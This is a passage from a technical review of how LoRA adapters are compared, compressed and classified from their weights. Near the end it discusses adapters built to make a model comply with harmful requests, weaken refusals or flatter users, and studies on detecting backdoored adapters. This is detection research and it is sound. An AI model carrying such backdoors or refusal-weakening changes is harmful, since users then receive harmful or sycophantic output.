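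Ying and colleagues trained all 15 of their adapters on the same task and data, so their results can't show whether anything transfers to another domain. They do provide a baseline for a study that tests this. A cosine similarity of 0.03 between two adapters from different domains isn't evidence that they learned different things, because two adapters from the same domain can score just as low.

### Weighting an update by its inputs

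An alternative to comparing raw weights is to take into account which inputs each layer actually receives. Let h be the hidden state that enters the adapted layer, and let

Σ = E[hhᵀ]

be the average of hhᵀ over the inputs in one domain. (This Σ is unrelated to the diagonal matrix of singular values in SVD.) Its square root Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Multiplying by it gives more weight to directions in which the inputs are large. Du and colleagues compare adapters by the product

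M = BAΣ^(1/2)

which they call the input-aware action matrix. It depends on A and B only through BA, so switching to an equivalent pair of factors doesn't change it. For two updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ that receive the same inputs,

‖(ΔW₁ − ΔW₂)Σ^(1/2)‖² = E‖(ΔW₁ − ΔW₂)h‖²

The left side is the squared distance between the two weighted updates, and the right side is the average squared difference between what the updates add to the output. Differences along directions that never occur in the inputs do not affect this distance.

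Du and colleagues give an example in which the raw weights are misleading. Two clients have layers with two input features and one output. At client 1 the features have typical sizes of 10 and 1, and at client 2 they have typical sizes of 1 and 10. Both clients have B = 1, and their A matrices are

A₁ = (0.1, 1) and A₂ = (1, 0.1)

The cosine between these rows is 0.2/1.01 = 0.198, and the overlap is its square, 0.039, so the weights look almost perpendicular. With the input weighting, however,

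M₁ = (0.1 × 10, 1 × 1) = (1, 1) and M₂ = (1 × 1, 0.1 × 10) = (1, 1)

Each adapter has its smaller weight on the feature that is larger at its own client, so the two features contribute equally at both clients. The adapters therefore have the same effect relative to their local inputs.

But neither adapter could replace the other. For the input (10, 1), which is typical of client 1, the first adapter adds 2 and the second would add 10.1. If we moved the first adapter to client 2, the average square of its output would rise from 2 to 100. So when two domains have different inputs, a match between M₁ and M₂ means that the adapters respond to the same direction after rescaling, but not that either adapter, or its A, would work in the other domain.

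In the RoBERTa experiment, input weighting revealed a similarity that was not visible in the A matrices. The table shows how much the input directions of M overlap between clients when the data is divided randomly.

| Directions compared | Common start | Independent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading direction | 0.978 | 0.814 |
| First two | 0.825 | 0.452 |
| All | 0.876 | 0.159 |

Adapters trained from independent starts agreed mainly in the leading direction. This direction accounted for 97% of the squared size of what the update added on held-out inputs, so disagreement in the other seven directions had little effect on the output.

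Any updates would agree somewhat, because the clients use the same base model and similar sentences. To measure this, Du and colleagues built a control that replaced each update's input directions with random ones but kept its singular values and the client's Σ. Averaged over the different ways of dividing the data, the leading directions overlapped by 0.248 in the control and 0.811 in the real adapters. A direction estimated from two clients captured 83% of the squared size of the third adapter's effect, compared with 53% in the control. Directions two to eight did worse than the control on average.

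So training did make the adapters more alike, though perhaps in an uninteresting way. The gradient is weighted by the inputs, so training pulls every adapter towards directions in which the hidden states are large, even if the tasks have little in common. Σ also includes the average hidden state, because Du and colleagues don't subtract it. An adapter that responded mainly to this average would add nearly the same vector for every input.

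Their own training method, FedSAIL, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Clients share only a leading input direction, not A or B, and training penalizes effects outside that direction. In a one-seed comparison, accuracy averaged 89.02% when the direction came from M, 88.92% when it came from AΣ^(1/2), which leaves out B, and 66.68% when it came from BA without the input weighting. Information about the inputs mattered far more than B, the factor that usually changes most in training. However, the penalty was input-weighted in every version, which puts the unweighted directions at a disadvantage. Sharing a direction also brought only a modest gain over training alone, with FedSAIL averaging 89.3% over three seeds and clients that trained alone averaging 88.5%.

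### Two domains crossed with two tasks

To separate task from domain, Du and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. Sentences generated from templates described either films or products, and the model had to identify either their sentiment or their grammatical tense. Within a domain, the two tasks used the same sentences with different instructions and labels. They trained two adapters for each of the four combinations of task and domain, and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

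The overlap between the A matrices, without any input weighting, already depended on the task:

| Pair of adapters | Common start | Independent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain, same task | 0.941 | 0.081 |
| Different domains, same task | 0.908 | 0.069 |
| Same domain, different tasks | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Different domains, different tasks | 0.822 | 0.036 |

The overlap expected by chance is 4/768 = 0.005. When the adapters were initialized independently, changing the domain lowered the overlap only slightly, while changing the task roughly halved it. All four values are low, but even the lowest is about seven times chance, so these A matrices learned something in common.

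The leading direction of M also agreed more between two adapters for the same task in different domains than between two adapters for different tasks in the same domain. With independent starts, the difference was 0.16 when Du and colleagues computed Σ from the tokens of the sentence, 0.19 for the instruction and 0.21 for the last token before the answer. Averaged over all pairs, sharing a task raised the agreement by 0.20 to 0.24, while sharing a domain raised it by only 0.01 to 0.04. Adapters for different tasks still had an overlap of about 0.65. The task had the clearest effect in the later layers. At the last token before the answer, the early layers agreed closely even across tasks.

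Du and colleagues found a similar difference between early and late layers on real datasets. Eight clients trained RoBERTa-large adapters on film reviews, product reviews, pairs of questions, or questions paired with possible answers. In the last six of the 24 layers, agreement between clients fell below 0.6 with all three seeds. When the researchers stopped sharing directions in those layers, accuracy stayed about the same (90.1%, compared with 90.0% when they shared directions in every layer).

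The GPT-2 study is the most direct evidence here that adapters for one task resemble each other across domains, but it is an easy test because short template sentences about films and products are much more alike than, say, legal contracts and medical notes. The prompts for the two tasks also contained different instructions, which change the hidden states that reach the adapter. Some of the apparent effect of the task could therefore come from the instruction's wording.

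The result also depends on how many directions are counted. When all four were counted, using only the tokens of the sentence, the domain mattered more than the task by 0.06 to 0.07 for adapters with a common initialization. For adapters with independent initializations, the task still mattered more, but only by 0.03 to 0.05.

Finally, these comparisons cover only the input side. Two adapters can respond to the same input direction but write opposite vectors, as they might if one learned to label positive reviews "good" and the other "bad". A direction is stable only if it has the same meaning and the same effect in both domains, so a shared input direction is not enough to establish stability.

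### Reconciling the leading direction with the rest

Hu and colleagues found that leading directions overlapped strongly between seeds, while Ban and Ji found that A matrices from different seeds had little in common. Both can be true of the same adapters, because measuring overlap across the whole space averages one shared direction with many unshared ones.

Suppose that A starts with eight perpendicular rows of length s. Training then adds a vector of length 2s to one row, perpendicular to all the starting rows, and adds the same vector whatever the seed. The changed row is now the longest, with length √5·s, so it is the leading direction of A. Its squared cosine with the added vector is 4/5. Because the starting rows of two seeds are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, three measurements follow:

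- The leading directions of two seeds have an overlap of (4/5)² = 0.64.
- The whole A matrices of two seeds have an overlap of 0.64/8 = 0.08.
- Each A has an overlap of (7 + 1/5)/8 = 0.90 with its own start.

A reader would conclude from the first number alone that both runs had found the same direction, from the second that they had almost nothing in common, and from the third that A had hardly moved. At rank 64, the overlap between the whole matrices would be just 0.01. The measured values for M in the RoBERTa experiment follow this pattern. The overlap over eight directions is 0.159, which amounts to 1.3 shared directions, while the leading direction alone has an overlap of 0.814.

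The optimiser probably matters too. Du and colleagues trained the RoBERTa adapters with plain stochastic gradient descent, which barely moves A, and the overlap between A matrices from independent starts stayed at chance. For GPT-2 they used AdamW, a version of Adam, and the overlap between adapters for the same task and domain reached about fifteen times chance in the same number of steps. Hu and colleagues also used AdamW. The RoBERTa and GPT-2 experiments also differ in model, rank and data, so the optimiser may not explain the whole difference, but Adam would be expected to increase the overlap because it rescales small gradients. A therefore seems to stay close to its random start in some training set-ups but not in others.

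Even a real overlap between seeds doesn't have to come from the task. In the GPT-2 study, the A matrices of adapters for different tasks overlapped nearly half as much as those of adapters for the same task. Part of the overlap between two runs seems to come from the base model and its inputs. Hu and colleagues' comparison of seeds can't separate this part from the task's contribution. That would require adapters for other tasks, trained on the same base model from independent starts.

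## Shared subspaces in large collections of adapters

Researchers who compared a few adapters at a time found that different runs share a leading direction and little else. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that networks with the same architecture converge, layer by layer, on one low-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". The evidence comes from more than 1,100 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. If this holds for adapters, the A and B matrices for a new task would be combinations of a few known directions, and training would only have to find the coefficients.

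### From 500 adapters to one basis

Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, had trained the Mistral adapters, each at rank 16 and each on a different task from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. For each adapted weight matrix, Kaushik and colleagues treat A and B separately. For A, the procedure is as follows:

1. Stack the A matrices. Each has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers, so 500 adapters give 8,000 rows.
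2. Compute the average row μ and subtract it from every row.
3. Apply SVD to the result. The right singular vectors are the shared directions, and the squared singular values measure how much the rows vary along each.
4. Keep the first k directions as the columns of a matrix V.
5. Rebuild each row x as μ + VVᵀ(x − μ).

This is principal component analysis. Only the k coefficients in Vᵀ(x − μ) need to be stored for that row. With k = 16, an adapter's A shrinks from 65,536 numbers to 256, plus the directions that all the adapters share.

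Kaushik and colleagues found that 16 or fewer directions capture most of the variance in every layer. They then rebuilt the adapters for a few tasks in the collection and a few they had left out, and the rebuilt adapters performed well on both. They report that the shared version takes 19 times less memory than the 500 originals, which suggests that they used more than 16 directions for the rebuilding. The adapters cover the query, key and value matrices, so 16 directions would reduce memory about 140 times, while a 19-fold reduction corresponds to more than 100 directions.

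They also varied the number of adapters used to build the basis and tested each basis on nine held-out tasks. The scores use Rouge-L, another measure of how closely the output matches a reference answer.

| Source of the adapter | Average Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt with a basis from 50 adapters | 55.8 |
| Rebuilt with a basis from 150 adapters | 66.1 |
| Rebuilt with a basis from 250 adapters | 71.9 |
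| Rebuilt with a basis from 450 adapters | 72.3 |
| The task's own adapter, unchanged | 73.7 |

With 450 adapters, the rebuilt versions keep 98% of the original score. But the coefficients come from projecting an adapter already trained on the held-out task, so the result shows that a new adapter can be compressed with directions from other adapters, but not that those directions are enough to learn the task. The result also depends on k. The A matrices of 450 adapters have 7,200 rows between them, enough to span all 4,096 input dimensions, so a basis that kept every direction could rebuild any A. We would also need Mistral's score without an adapter to know how much of the 55.8 comes from the base model.

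As a control, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters from the strongest of the leftover directions, and performance dropped sharply. But the leftover directions have less variance by construction, so this version keeps less of each adapter. The same thing would happen with a single adapter split into its strong and weak directions. A fairer control would keep the same amount of the update in each version, as in Kim and colleagues' deletion experiment.

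A second experiment used public adapters that make Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, imitate the styles of artists and film directors. For each of ten styles, Kaushik and colleagues built 16 directions from the other adapters and projected the style's own adapter onto them. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text description, averaged 19.83 for the rebuilt adapters and 19.73 for the originals. Nearly half of this small gain comes from one style. CLIP is also an imprecise measure of style, because an image could match its description well even if it had lost some of the artist's style.

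### Training only the coefficients

A stronger test is to freeze the shared directions and train new coefficients on a task that wasn't used to find them. Kaushik and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-base on six GLUE tasks, finding the directions for each task from the adapters for the other five. The average score was 84.01, compared with 83.67 for ordinary LoRA. The whole advantage comes from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 59.56 to 61.82. LoRA averaged slightly higher on the other five tasks. Still, it is impressive that the method matched LoRA while training so few parameters.

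Using shared directions worked less well for image classification. With four shared directions and about 10,000 trained parameters, a vision transformer reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% after full fine-tuning. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, it reached 90.1%, compared with 98.8% after full fine-tuning.

Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, applied the idea to tasks that arrive one after another, when the earlier training data is no longer available. In their method, Share, the update to a weight matrix is

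ΔW = (βE₁)(αE₂)ᵀ

where the columns of β are k shared output directions, the columns of α are k shared input directions, and E₁ and E₂ are k × p matrices of coefficients for one task. In the RoBERTa experiment, k was 32 and p was 8, so each task has 2 × 32 × 8 = 512 coefficients per matrix. An ordinary rank-32 adapter has 49,152 numbers.

For each new task, Share trains a few temporary directions along with their coefficients. It then rebuilds the earlier adapters from their stored coefficients and stacks them with the new one. Finally, it repeats the SVD and recalculates every task's coefficients, which requires no data.

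On the same six GLUE tasks, Share averaged 78.69 under these strict conditions, while separate LoRA adapters averaged 83.43. About two-thirds of the gap comes from MRPC, a paraphrase recognition test that was the second task to arrive. Share scored 68.38% on it, the same as a model that always answers "paraphrase", and the score did not recover as later tasks arrived. When Kaushik and colleagues relaxed the rules and retrained the coefficients with some of the earlier data, MRPC rose to 86.99% and the average to 83.44. This shows that the final directions were adequate for MRPC but the strict procedure had not found useful coefficients for them.

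This is fairly good evidence that a basis built from several tasks can be reused, but we don't know how much of the benefit comes from these particular directions. A random basis of the same size would be the natural control. This control matters because in Zhu and colleagues' GLUE tests, a random A did as well as a trained one, but a random B did not. A learned basis may therefore help more on the output side.

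On nine held-out tasks for Mistral, Share did much worse than the tasks' original adapters, with an average score of 55.89 compared with 73.75. It maintained a basis of 32 directions as adapters from the 500 arrived in stages. A basis computed all at once from 450 adapters had come close to the originals. Share's basis may have been too small, or the repeated compression may have discarded directions that the new tasks needed.

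Kaushik and colleagues also report that three runs of Share, starting from different subsets of the GLUE tasks, converged on nearly the same subspace by the last step. This is weaker evidence for a universal subspace than it seems, because by then the runs had presumably seen the same six tasks.

### Did the adapters start from the same A?

Sixteen is also the rank of the Mistral adapters, and this may not be a coincidence. If all 500 runs started with the same A, and A then hardly changed, as in some of the experiments that compared seeds, the 8,000 rows in the stack would be 500 near-copies of the same 16 rows. Sixteen directions would then hold almost all the variance, whatever the tasks were and even if the adapters were untrained.

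In 8,000 random rows of length 4,096, the strongest 16 directions hold only about 1% of the variance. If the runs started independently and A stayed near its starting values, the trained matrices would look much the same. So if A really is concentrated in 16 directions, either the runs started from the same values or, more surprisingly, training moved A a long way in directions common to hundreds of tasks.

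Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues give the rank, base model and tuning procedure in their main text, but not whether the runs started from the same A. The runs could have shared a starting A unintentionally if a script set the same random seed for every task. B is therefore the better place to look for a shared subspace, because it starts at zero in every run.

A shared initialization can't explain why performance on held-out tasks rose from 55.8 with a basis from 50 adapters to 72.3 with a basis from 450. One adapter would be enough to reveal the initialization, so both bases would contain it equally. The additional adapters may have supplied directions that training added to A and B. Alternatively, the basis may just have grown with the collection, if Kaushik and colleagues chose k by the share of variance to keep.

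### Stored factors and whole updates

The basis also depends on how each adapter is written down. Leaving aside the centring, the directions for B are the leading eigenvectors of

B₁B₁ᵀ + B₂B₂ᵀ + … + B₅₀₀B₅₀₀ᵀ

Multiplying one adapter's B by 10 and dividing its A by 10 makes its term in this sum 100 times as large. The adapter can then dominate the directions for B, while it almost disappears from the corresponding sum for A. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes the stored factors and not the update BA, and suggest decomposing ΔW instead.

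Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues had already done something close to this for a practical reason, to fit many adapters into a graphics processor's memory. They approximate each update as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

where all the adapters share U and V, and each has its own small matrix Σᵢ. This uses only the product of each adapter's factors, so it avoids the scaling problem.

In this analysis of adapters from the same Mistral collection, the number of directions needed grew with the number of adapters. For collections of up to 100 adapters, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues recommend about half as many directions as adapters, plus seven, or 57 directions for 100 adapters. For larger collections, they sort the adapters into clusters and give each cluster its own U and V. One setting that preserved performance for more than 1,000 adapters used 25 clusters with about 15 directions each. These results seem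 to conflict with the idea that 16 directions serve every task. The researchers also prove that a shared basis reproduces the adapters exactly only if it spans everything the adapters span, and they expect training noise to make that space almost always as large as possible.

They also found that an adapter can work well even when it is reconstructed poorly. Settings with a relative reconstruction error below 0.6 reliably kept at least 99% of the original performance, and some compressed adapters did better than the originals. Much of what an adapter learns in training therefore seems unnecessary for its task. This makes good task scores weaker evidence of a shared subspace, since a rebuilt adapter can score well even when much of the original lies outside the basis.

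### Shared coordinates or shared meaning

To see how much real adapters have in common, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues also compressed a collection of random LoRAs for comparison. The reconstruction error for the real adapters was large, but significantly lower than for the random ones, so the real adapters share something. But random matrices are a weak baseline, because they have no common initialization and were not shaped by a base model.

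Two other null collections would be more informative. Untrained adapters with the same starting values as the real ones would show how much of the basis comes from initialisation. Adapters trained on the same texts with shuffled answers would show how much comes from the base model and its inputs. Only shared structure that remained after both comparisons would be evidence that the tasks have something in common.

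Even that remainder might not extend to other domains. The 500 tasks vary in content, but all consist of text with written instructions, and the adapters share a base model, rank and training procedure. Kaushik and colleagues call their held-out tasks out-of-distribution, but these also come from Natural Instructions. The experiment therefore tests transfer to new tasks with the same kind of input, not to another domain in the sense used here.

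Adapters that share directions do not necessarily share knowledge. Suppose the shared basis includes an output direction u and an input direction v. The updates uvᵀ and −uvᵀ both lie in the shared subspace, with coefficients 1 and −1, yet each undoes the other. An update's effect depends on its coefficients as well as on the basis.

Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues were concerned that joint compression might leak private information between users, so they checked whether an adapter for one task got better at a second task after they compressed it together with the second task's adapter. It did not, even though the two adapters shared a basis. Kaushik and colleagues list the limited interpretability of the shared directions as a weakness of their analysis. Their coefficient training gives some support to factor reuse, one of the three claims about transfer, but they have no evidence yet that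 any single direction keeps its meaning across tasks.

### What the theorems assume

Kaushik and colleagues' main theorem is about estimating a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. It represents each task by its ideal predictor, a function treated as a vector, and assumes that the tasks come independently from one fixed distribution. The subspace to be estimated consists of the k directions along which these predictors are largest on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most

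(2/γ) · (3b²√(ln(2/δ)/T) + 2bη + η²)

where T is the number of tasks, b is an upper limit on the size of the ideal predictors, η is an upper limit on the error of each learned predictor, and γ is the gap between the k-th and the next eigenvalue. More tasks shrink the first term, and better training shrinks the other two.

The theorem shows that one can find the leading k-dimensional subspace of any distribution of tasks with a gap after the k-th eigenvalue. It does not prove that the tasks share a small subspace, because the leading subspace may hold only a small part of the variation. The theorem is about predictors rather than A and B, and it doesn't cover a change in the distribution of tasks. Kaushik and colleagues describe the effect of such a change as an open question.

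Kaushik and colleagues have become more careful in some of their claims. In February 2026, they wrote in the Share paper that the hypothesis "has proven" that weights often converge to a shared subspace. The October 2026 revision of the original paper keeps its sweeping abstract, but its appendix gives only a sufficient condition for two networks to agree. The condition assumes that in each layer, training selects the directions along which the layer's inputs vary most. They say that establishing this for nonlinear networks in general remains an open problem.

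If the assumption is right, it favours the less exciting interpretation that adapters share directions mainly because they receive similar inputs from the same base model. Du and colleagues' results are also consistent with this interpretation.

The appendix also qualifies two other claims. The main text compares the shared basis with methods that merge several adapters into one model, and reports 83.5% of the original accuracy on eight image tasks, compared with 68.0% for the best alternative. According to the appendix, the shared version keeps separate coefficients for each task and uses the right ones at test time, so it doesn't have to combine the tasks into one set of weights. The appendix also lists the 500 vision transformers as fine-tuned versions of a single pretrained model, which means they had a common starting point, as the adapters did, although a caption in the main text describes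 them as "randomly initialized".

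## Predicting an adapter's training data and behaviour from its weights

Researchers can treat each adapter as a data point and train a classifier on many of them, instead of looking for directions that adapters share. The classifier then receives the weights of an adapter it hasn't seen and predicts what data the adapter was trained on, or how the model will behave with it. If it succeeds, the weights contain information about the training data, but not necessarily in a form the model could use in another domain.

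### Putting updates into a standard form

Many pairs of factors A and B give the same update. A classifier trained on the obvious input, a flat list of all the numbers in A and B, can therefore end up fitting the particular pair each run produced rather than the update itself.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, removed most of this ambiguity by giving the classifier the singular value decomposition of each update. Computing it from the full matrix ΔW would be slow for thousands of adapters, so they start with a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a set of perpendicular unit columns (Q) times a small triangular matrix (T):

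B = Q₁T₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂T₂, so BA = Q₁(T₁T₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only r × r. If its SVD is PΣSᵀ, then the output directions of BA are the columns of Q₁P, the input directions are the columns of Q₂S, and the singular values are those in Σ. At rank 1, with B the column (0, 3, 4) and A the row (2, 0, 0), the bracket is 5 × 2 = 10. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 makes this 50 × 0.2, which is still 10. Han and colleagues measured 0.78 milliseconds per update for this method and 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD.

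Each singular value, with its input and output directions, becomes one token for a Transformer. A first stage combines the tokens from each adapted matrix, giving more weight to larger singular values. A second stage combines the matrices into a single vector for the whole adapter, and a simple classifier makes the prediction from that vector. A fixed rule determines the signs of the directions, but the method is still weak when singular values are nearly equal.

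### Attributes, accuracy and task

Han and colleagues built three collections of rank-8 adapters to test whether a classifier could predict attributes of the training data from the weights. The first had 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on one celebrity's face, and the task was to predict 40 attributes such as grey hair. The second had 11,788 adapters, each trained on a single photograph of a bird. The third had 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one short text, and the task was to predict the emotions in it.

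The table gives the AUC in percent. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random adapter with an attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50. GLNet is an earlier method that reads A and B directly but has layers designed to treat equivalent pairs alike.

| Collection | Best classifier on raw factors | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 60.7 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Birds | 50.4 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
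| Emotions in text | 51.8 | 47.8 | 61.3 |

For faces, most of the difference in performance came from handling the ambiguity, and the choice of method had little effect. When Han and colleagues gave W2T's Transformer flattened factors instead of the standard form, its performance fell close to that of the other raw-factor classifiers. The result for text, an AUC of 61%, is much weaker. It is better than guessing, but one short text apparently leaves little in the weights that a classifier can connect with other texts.

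Predicting performance was easier. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, varying only training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. W2T predicted the accuracy of unseen adapters with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a correlation of 0.99. The best raw-factor classifier still reached a correlation of 0.92. The learning rates ranged from 0.000005 to 0.0003, so much of the variation in accuracy probably reflects how far training moved each adapter from its starting weights, which even a crude method can detect. None of the baselines predicts accuracy from the size of the update alone, so it is hard to say how much other information W2T uses.

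They then used the network trained on ARC-Easy to search for adapters by task, without further training. Given an adapter trained on a few examples of a task, the network ranked 1,296 others, with the aim of placing those for the same task first. The score, NDCG@10, is based on the correct adapters in the first ten places, with more weight for those nearer the top. Each of the four tasks made up about a quarter of the pool, so a random ranking would score about 25%.

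W2T averaged 65.7%, compared with 35.7% for the cosine similarity of the raw weights. But what the network learned from one task's adapters helped it recognise only some other tasks. It scored 99.1% on ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions of the same kind as ARC-Easy, and 88.0% on a programming task. It scored only 50.8% on yes-or-no questions and 25.0% on grade-school mathematics, which is no better than chance.

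Han and colleagues also trained W2T on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on face adapters for version 1.5. The AUC was 89.2%, compared with 89.3% for a classifier trained directly on version 1.5 adapters. The two base models are closely related, so their adapters presumably encode faces in similar ways. The experiment tested whether the classifier transfers, not whether a face adapter made for one version works in the other or whether any adapter works on something other than faces.

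### Recognising the domain of an unseen dataset

It is harder to test whether a classifier can tell the domain from the weights, because it can score well by recognising individual datasets. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) prevents this by always testing the classifier on a dataset it was not trained on. Rane trained 36 rank-16 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, using two seeds for each of 18 datasets. The datasets came from five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing), so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

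Rane compared three levels of access for the classifier. The first provided 48 statistics of the weights, such as the sizes of the updates and their largest singular values. The second provided statistics of the model's hidden states on 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." The third provided features of the model's answers to those prompts.

The 95% intervals in the table treat the two adapters for each dataset as one unit because they were trained on the same examples. The last column reports a separate test, in which a classifier trained on rank-16 adapters classified ten adapters of rank 8 or 64, again from unseen datasets.

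| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on unseen datasets | 95% interval | Correct at other ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19–64% | 3 of 10 |
| Hidden states | 61% | 42–81% | 6 of 10 |
| Answers | 64% | 42–86% | 8 of 10 |

The answers were the most informative and the weights the least, the reverse of what Rane had expected, although with only 18 datasets the intervals overlap heavily. The interval for weights includes chance, so this experiment alone does not show that the weights reveal the domain. Adding a third adapter per dataset, trained on a fresh sample of examples, barely changed the accuracies, which were then 41%, 65% and 63%.

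The rank test is smaller still, because the ten adapters cover only five datasets. Using the adapters' answers, the classifier made the same prediction for a dataset at every rank, so its 8 correct out of 10 amounts to four of the five datasets. Using their weights, it labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. Sizes and singular values change with rank, and the classifier seems to have treated these differences as differences in domain.

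A related problem affected *LoRAcles*, a project that trains language models to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. According to the project's model card, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, the first version scored 0% on a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours because the magnitudes of its inputs varied 32-fold across ranks. A later version scaled the inputs to keep their magnitudes consistent and peaked at 48.2%.

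The poor result for weights may be due more to Rane's choice of statistics than to the adapters. None of the 48 statistics captures the singular directions, where the content of an update would most likely be. Even so, a classifier using them identified the exact dataset every time when it had seen another adapter trained on that dataset. Recognising a dataset is therefore much easier than recognising a domain, and a study that tests only dataset recognition can overstate how much the weights reveal about domains.

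### Training objectives and harmful behaviour

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, did include directions. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" ones came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Fourteen were trained on reversed preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Eight of these learned to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul computed ten more without training, from differences in hidden states, intended to weaken refusals or make the model flatter its user. The remaining four came from an earlier pilot.

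The classifier used the size of each update, the spread of its singular values, and the cosines between its output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. It separated healthy from altered adapters, and each type from every other, with an AUC of 100%. The classifier gave by far the most weight to the cosines. Update size tracked training length but couldn't separate the two DPO objectives.

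This separation is less impressive than it looks. The test sets had only two to five adapters per type. All the DPO runs used the same seed and settings with 200 training examples, and runs for the same objective differed mainly in length. A test adapter was therefore probably close to a shorter or longer version of one in the training set, much as in Rane's test of recognising a known dataset. The comparison of healthy with altered adapters also can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the training method, because none of the healthy adapters were trained with DPO.

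Paul then measured how often each model complied with 330 harmful requests. The average was 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 26.6% for those trained to prefer harmful answers and 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and compliance was 0.72. However, the scores were close to 0 for every healthy adapter and close to 1 for every DPO adapter. If every DPO adapter complied more often than every healthy one, group membership alone would give a correlation of 0.85, so the 0.72 is no evidence that the score measures degrees of harmfulness.

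The classifier failed completely on adapters made in another way. After training on healthy and DPO adapters, it rated every computed adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0. Paul notes that the computed adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they may have looked unusual because they were broken. Either way, a low score from this classifier is little evidence about an adapter made by a method it hasn't seen.

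Attempts to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, have had similarly mixed results. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices and separated clean from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each update and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When given a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, along with one of 48 clean adapters. The summary was badly suited to these adapters because one of its main tables covered feed-forward matrices, which they don't change. Still, the result shows that a summary of an adapter's weights can miss a clear effect on behaviour.

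### Finding what an image adapter was trained to draw

All these classifiers need labelled examples of other adapters. A moderator of a model-sharing site may not have any, because the concept in a new adapter could be anything and the uploader's description may be false. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, instead search for a prompt that reveals the adapter's concept.

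Their method relies on the input directions. For an input x, the squared size of what the update adds is

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

where each v is an input direction and σ its singular value. A prompt whose words produce vectors along the leading directions therefore gets a strong response. Qiu and colleagues score each word by (v₁·x)²(v₂·x)², with x scaled to unit length, and combine the scores over the matrices that receive text. This is cheap because it requires no images. An evolutionary search assembles high-scoring words into prompts, and only the best prompts go to the image generator, with and without the adapter. The method finally picks a prompt whose images are consistent, resemble those from the other top prompts, and differ from what the base model draws.

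The benchmark has 164 adapters for real people, invented people, anime characters and artistic styles. Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between images generated from the chosen prompt and reference images of the true concept, where 0 means their CLIP image vectors point in the same direction. In the main comparison, the average distance was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also started without knowing the concept. Replacing the two leading input directions with two random ones raised the distance to 0.334, and using the two weakest raised it to 0.398. This is good evidence that the leading directions respond to what the adapter was trained to draw.

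Some of the signal comes from the name in the training captions. For an adapter of the video game character Chun-Li, the chosen prompt included "chunligirl". When Qiu and colleagues replaced the names with a meaningless string and retrained the adapters for people, the average distance rose from 0.129 to 0.252, still below their 0.3 threshold for a match. The directions therefore also seem to respond to descriptions of the person. Spreading the update over more directions rarely hid the concept. Among adapters that could still draw their subject after such training, only 4% escaped detection.

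### Information about a domain and representations the model can use

A classifier needs only a consistent difference between adapters. If training on medical text produced larger updates than training on code, the classifier could identify the domain from update size alone, even if no direction in the adapter had anything to do with medicine. Each dataset could also push the update in its own unrelated direction. Such directions are almost perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so a classifier that had seen other adapters for the same datasets could easily tell them apart, even if adapters for different datasets had nothing in common. Testing on unseen datasets, as Rane did, rules out the second explanation but not the first.

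*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) found that it was much easier to identify the document behind an adapter than to use the adapter's content to write that document. The paper used a network that turns "skills", documents that tell a model how to handle a kind of task, into adapters, one per document. From the weights alone, a classifier picked the correct document for all 37 test adapters from among 237 candidates. But a language model trained to write the document from the weights gained only about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens from the correct adapter. By comparison, naming one of the 11,000 training documents would take 13.4 bits.

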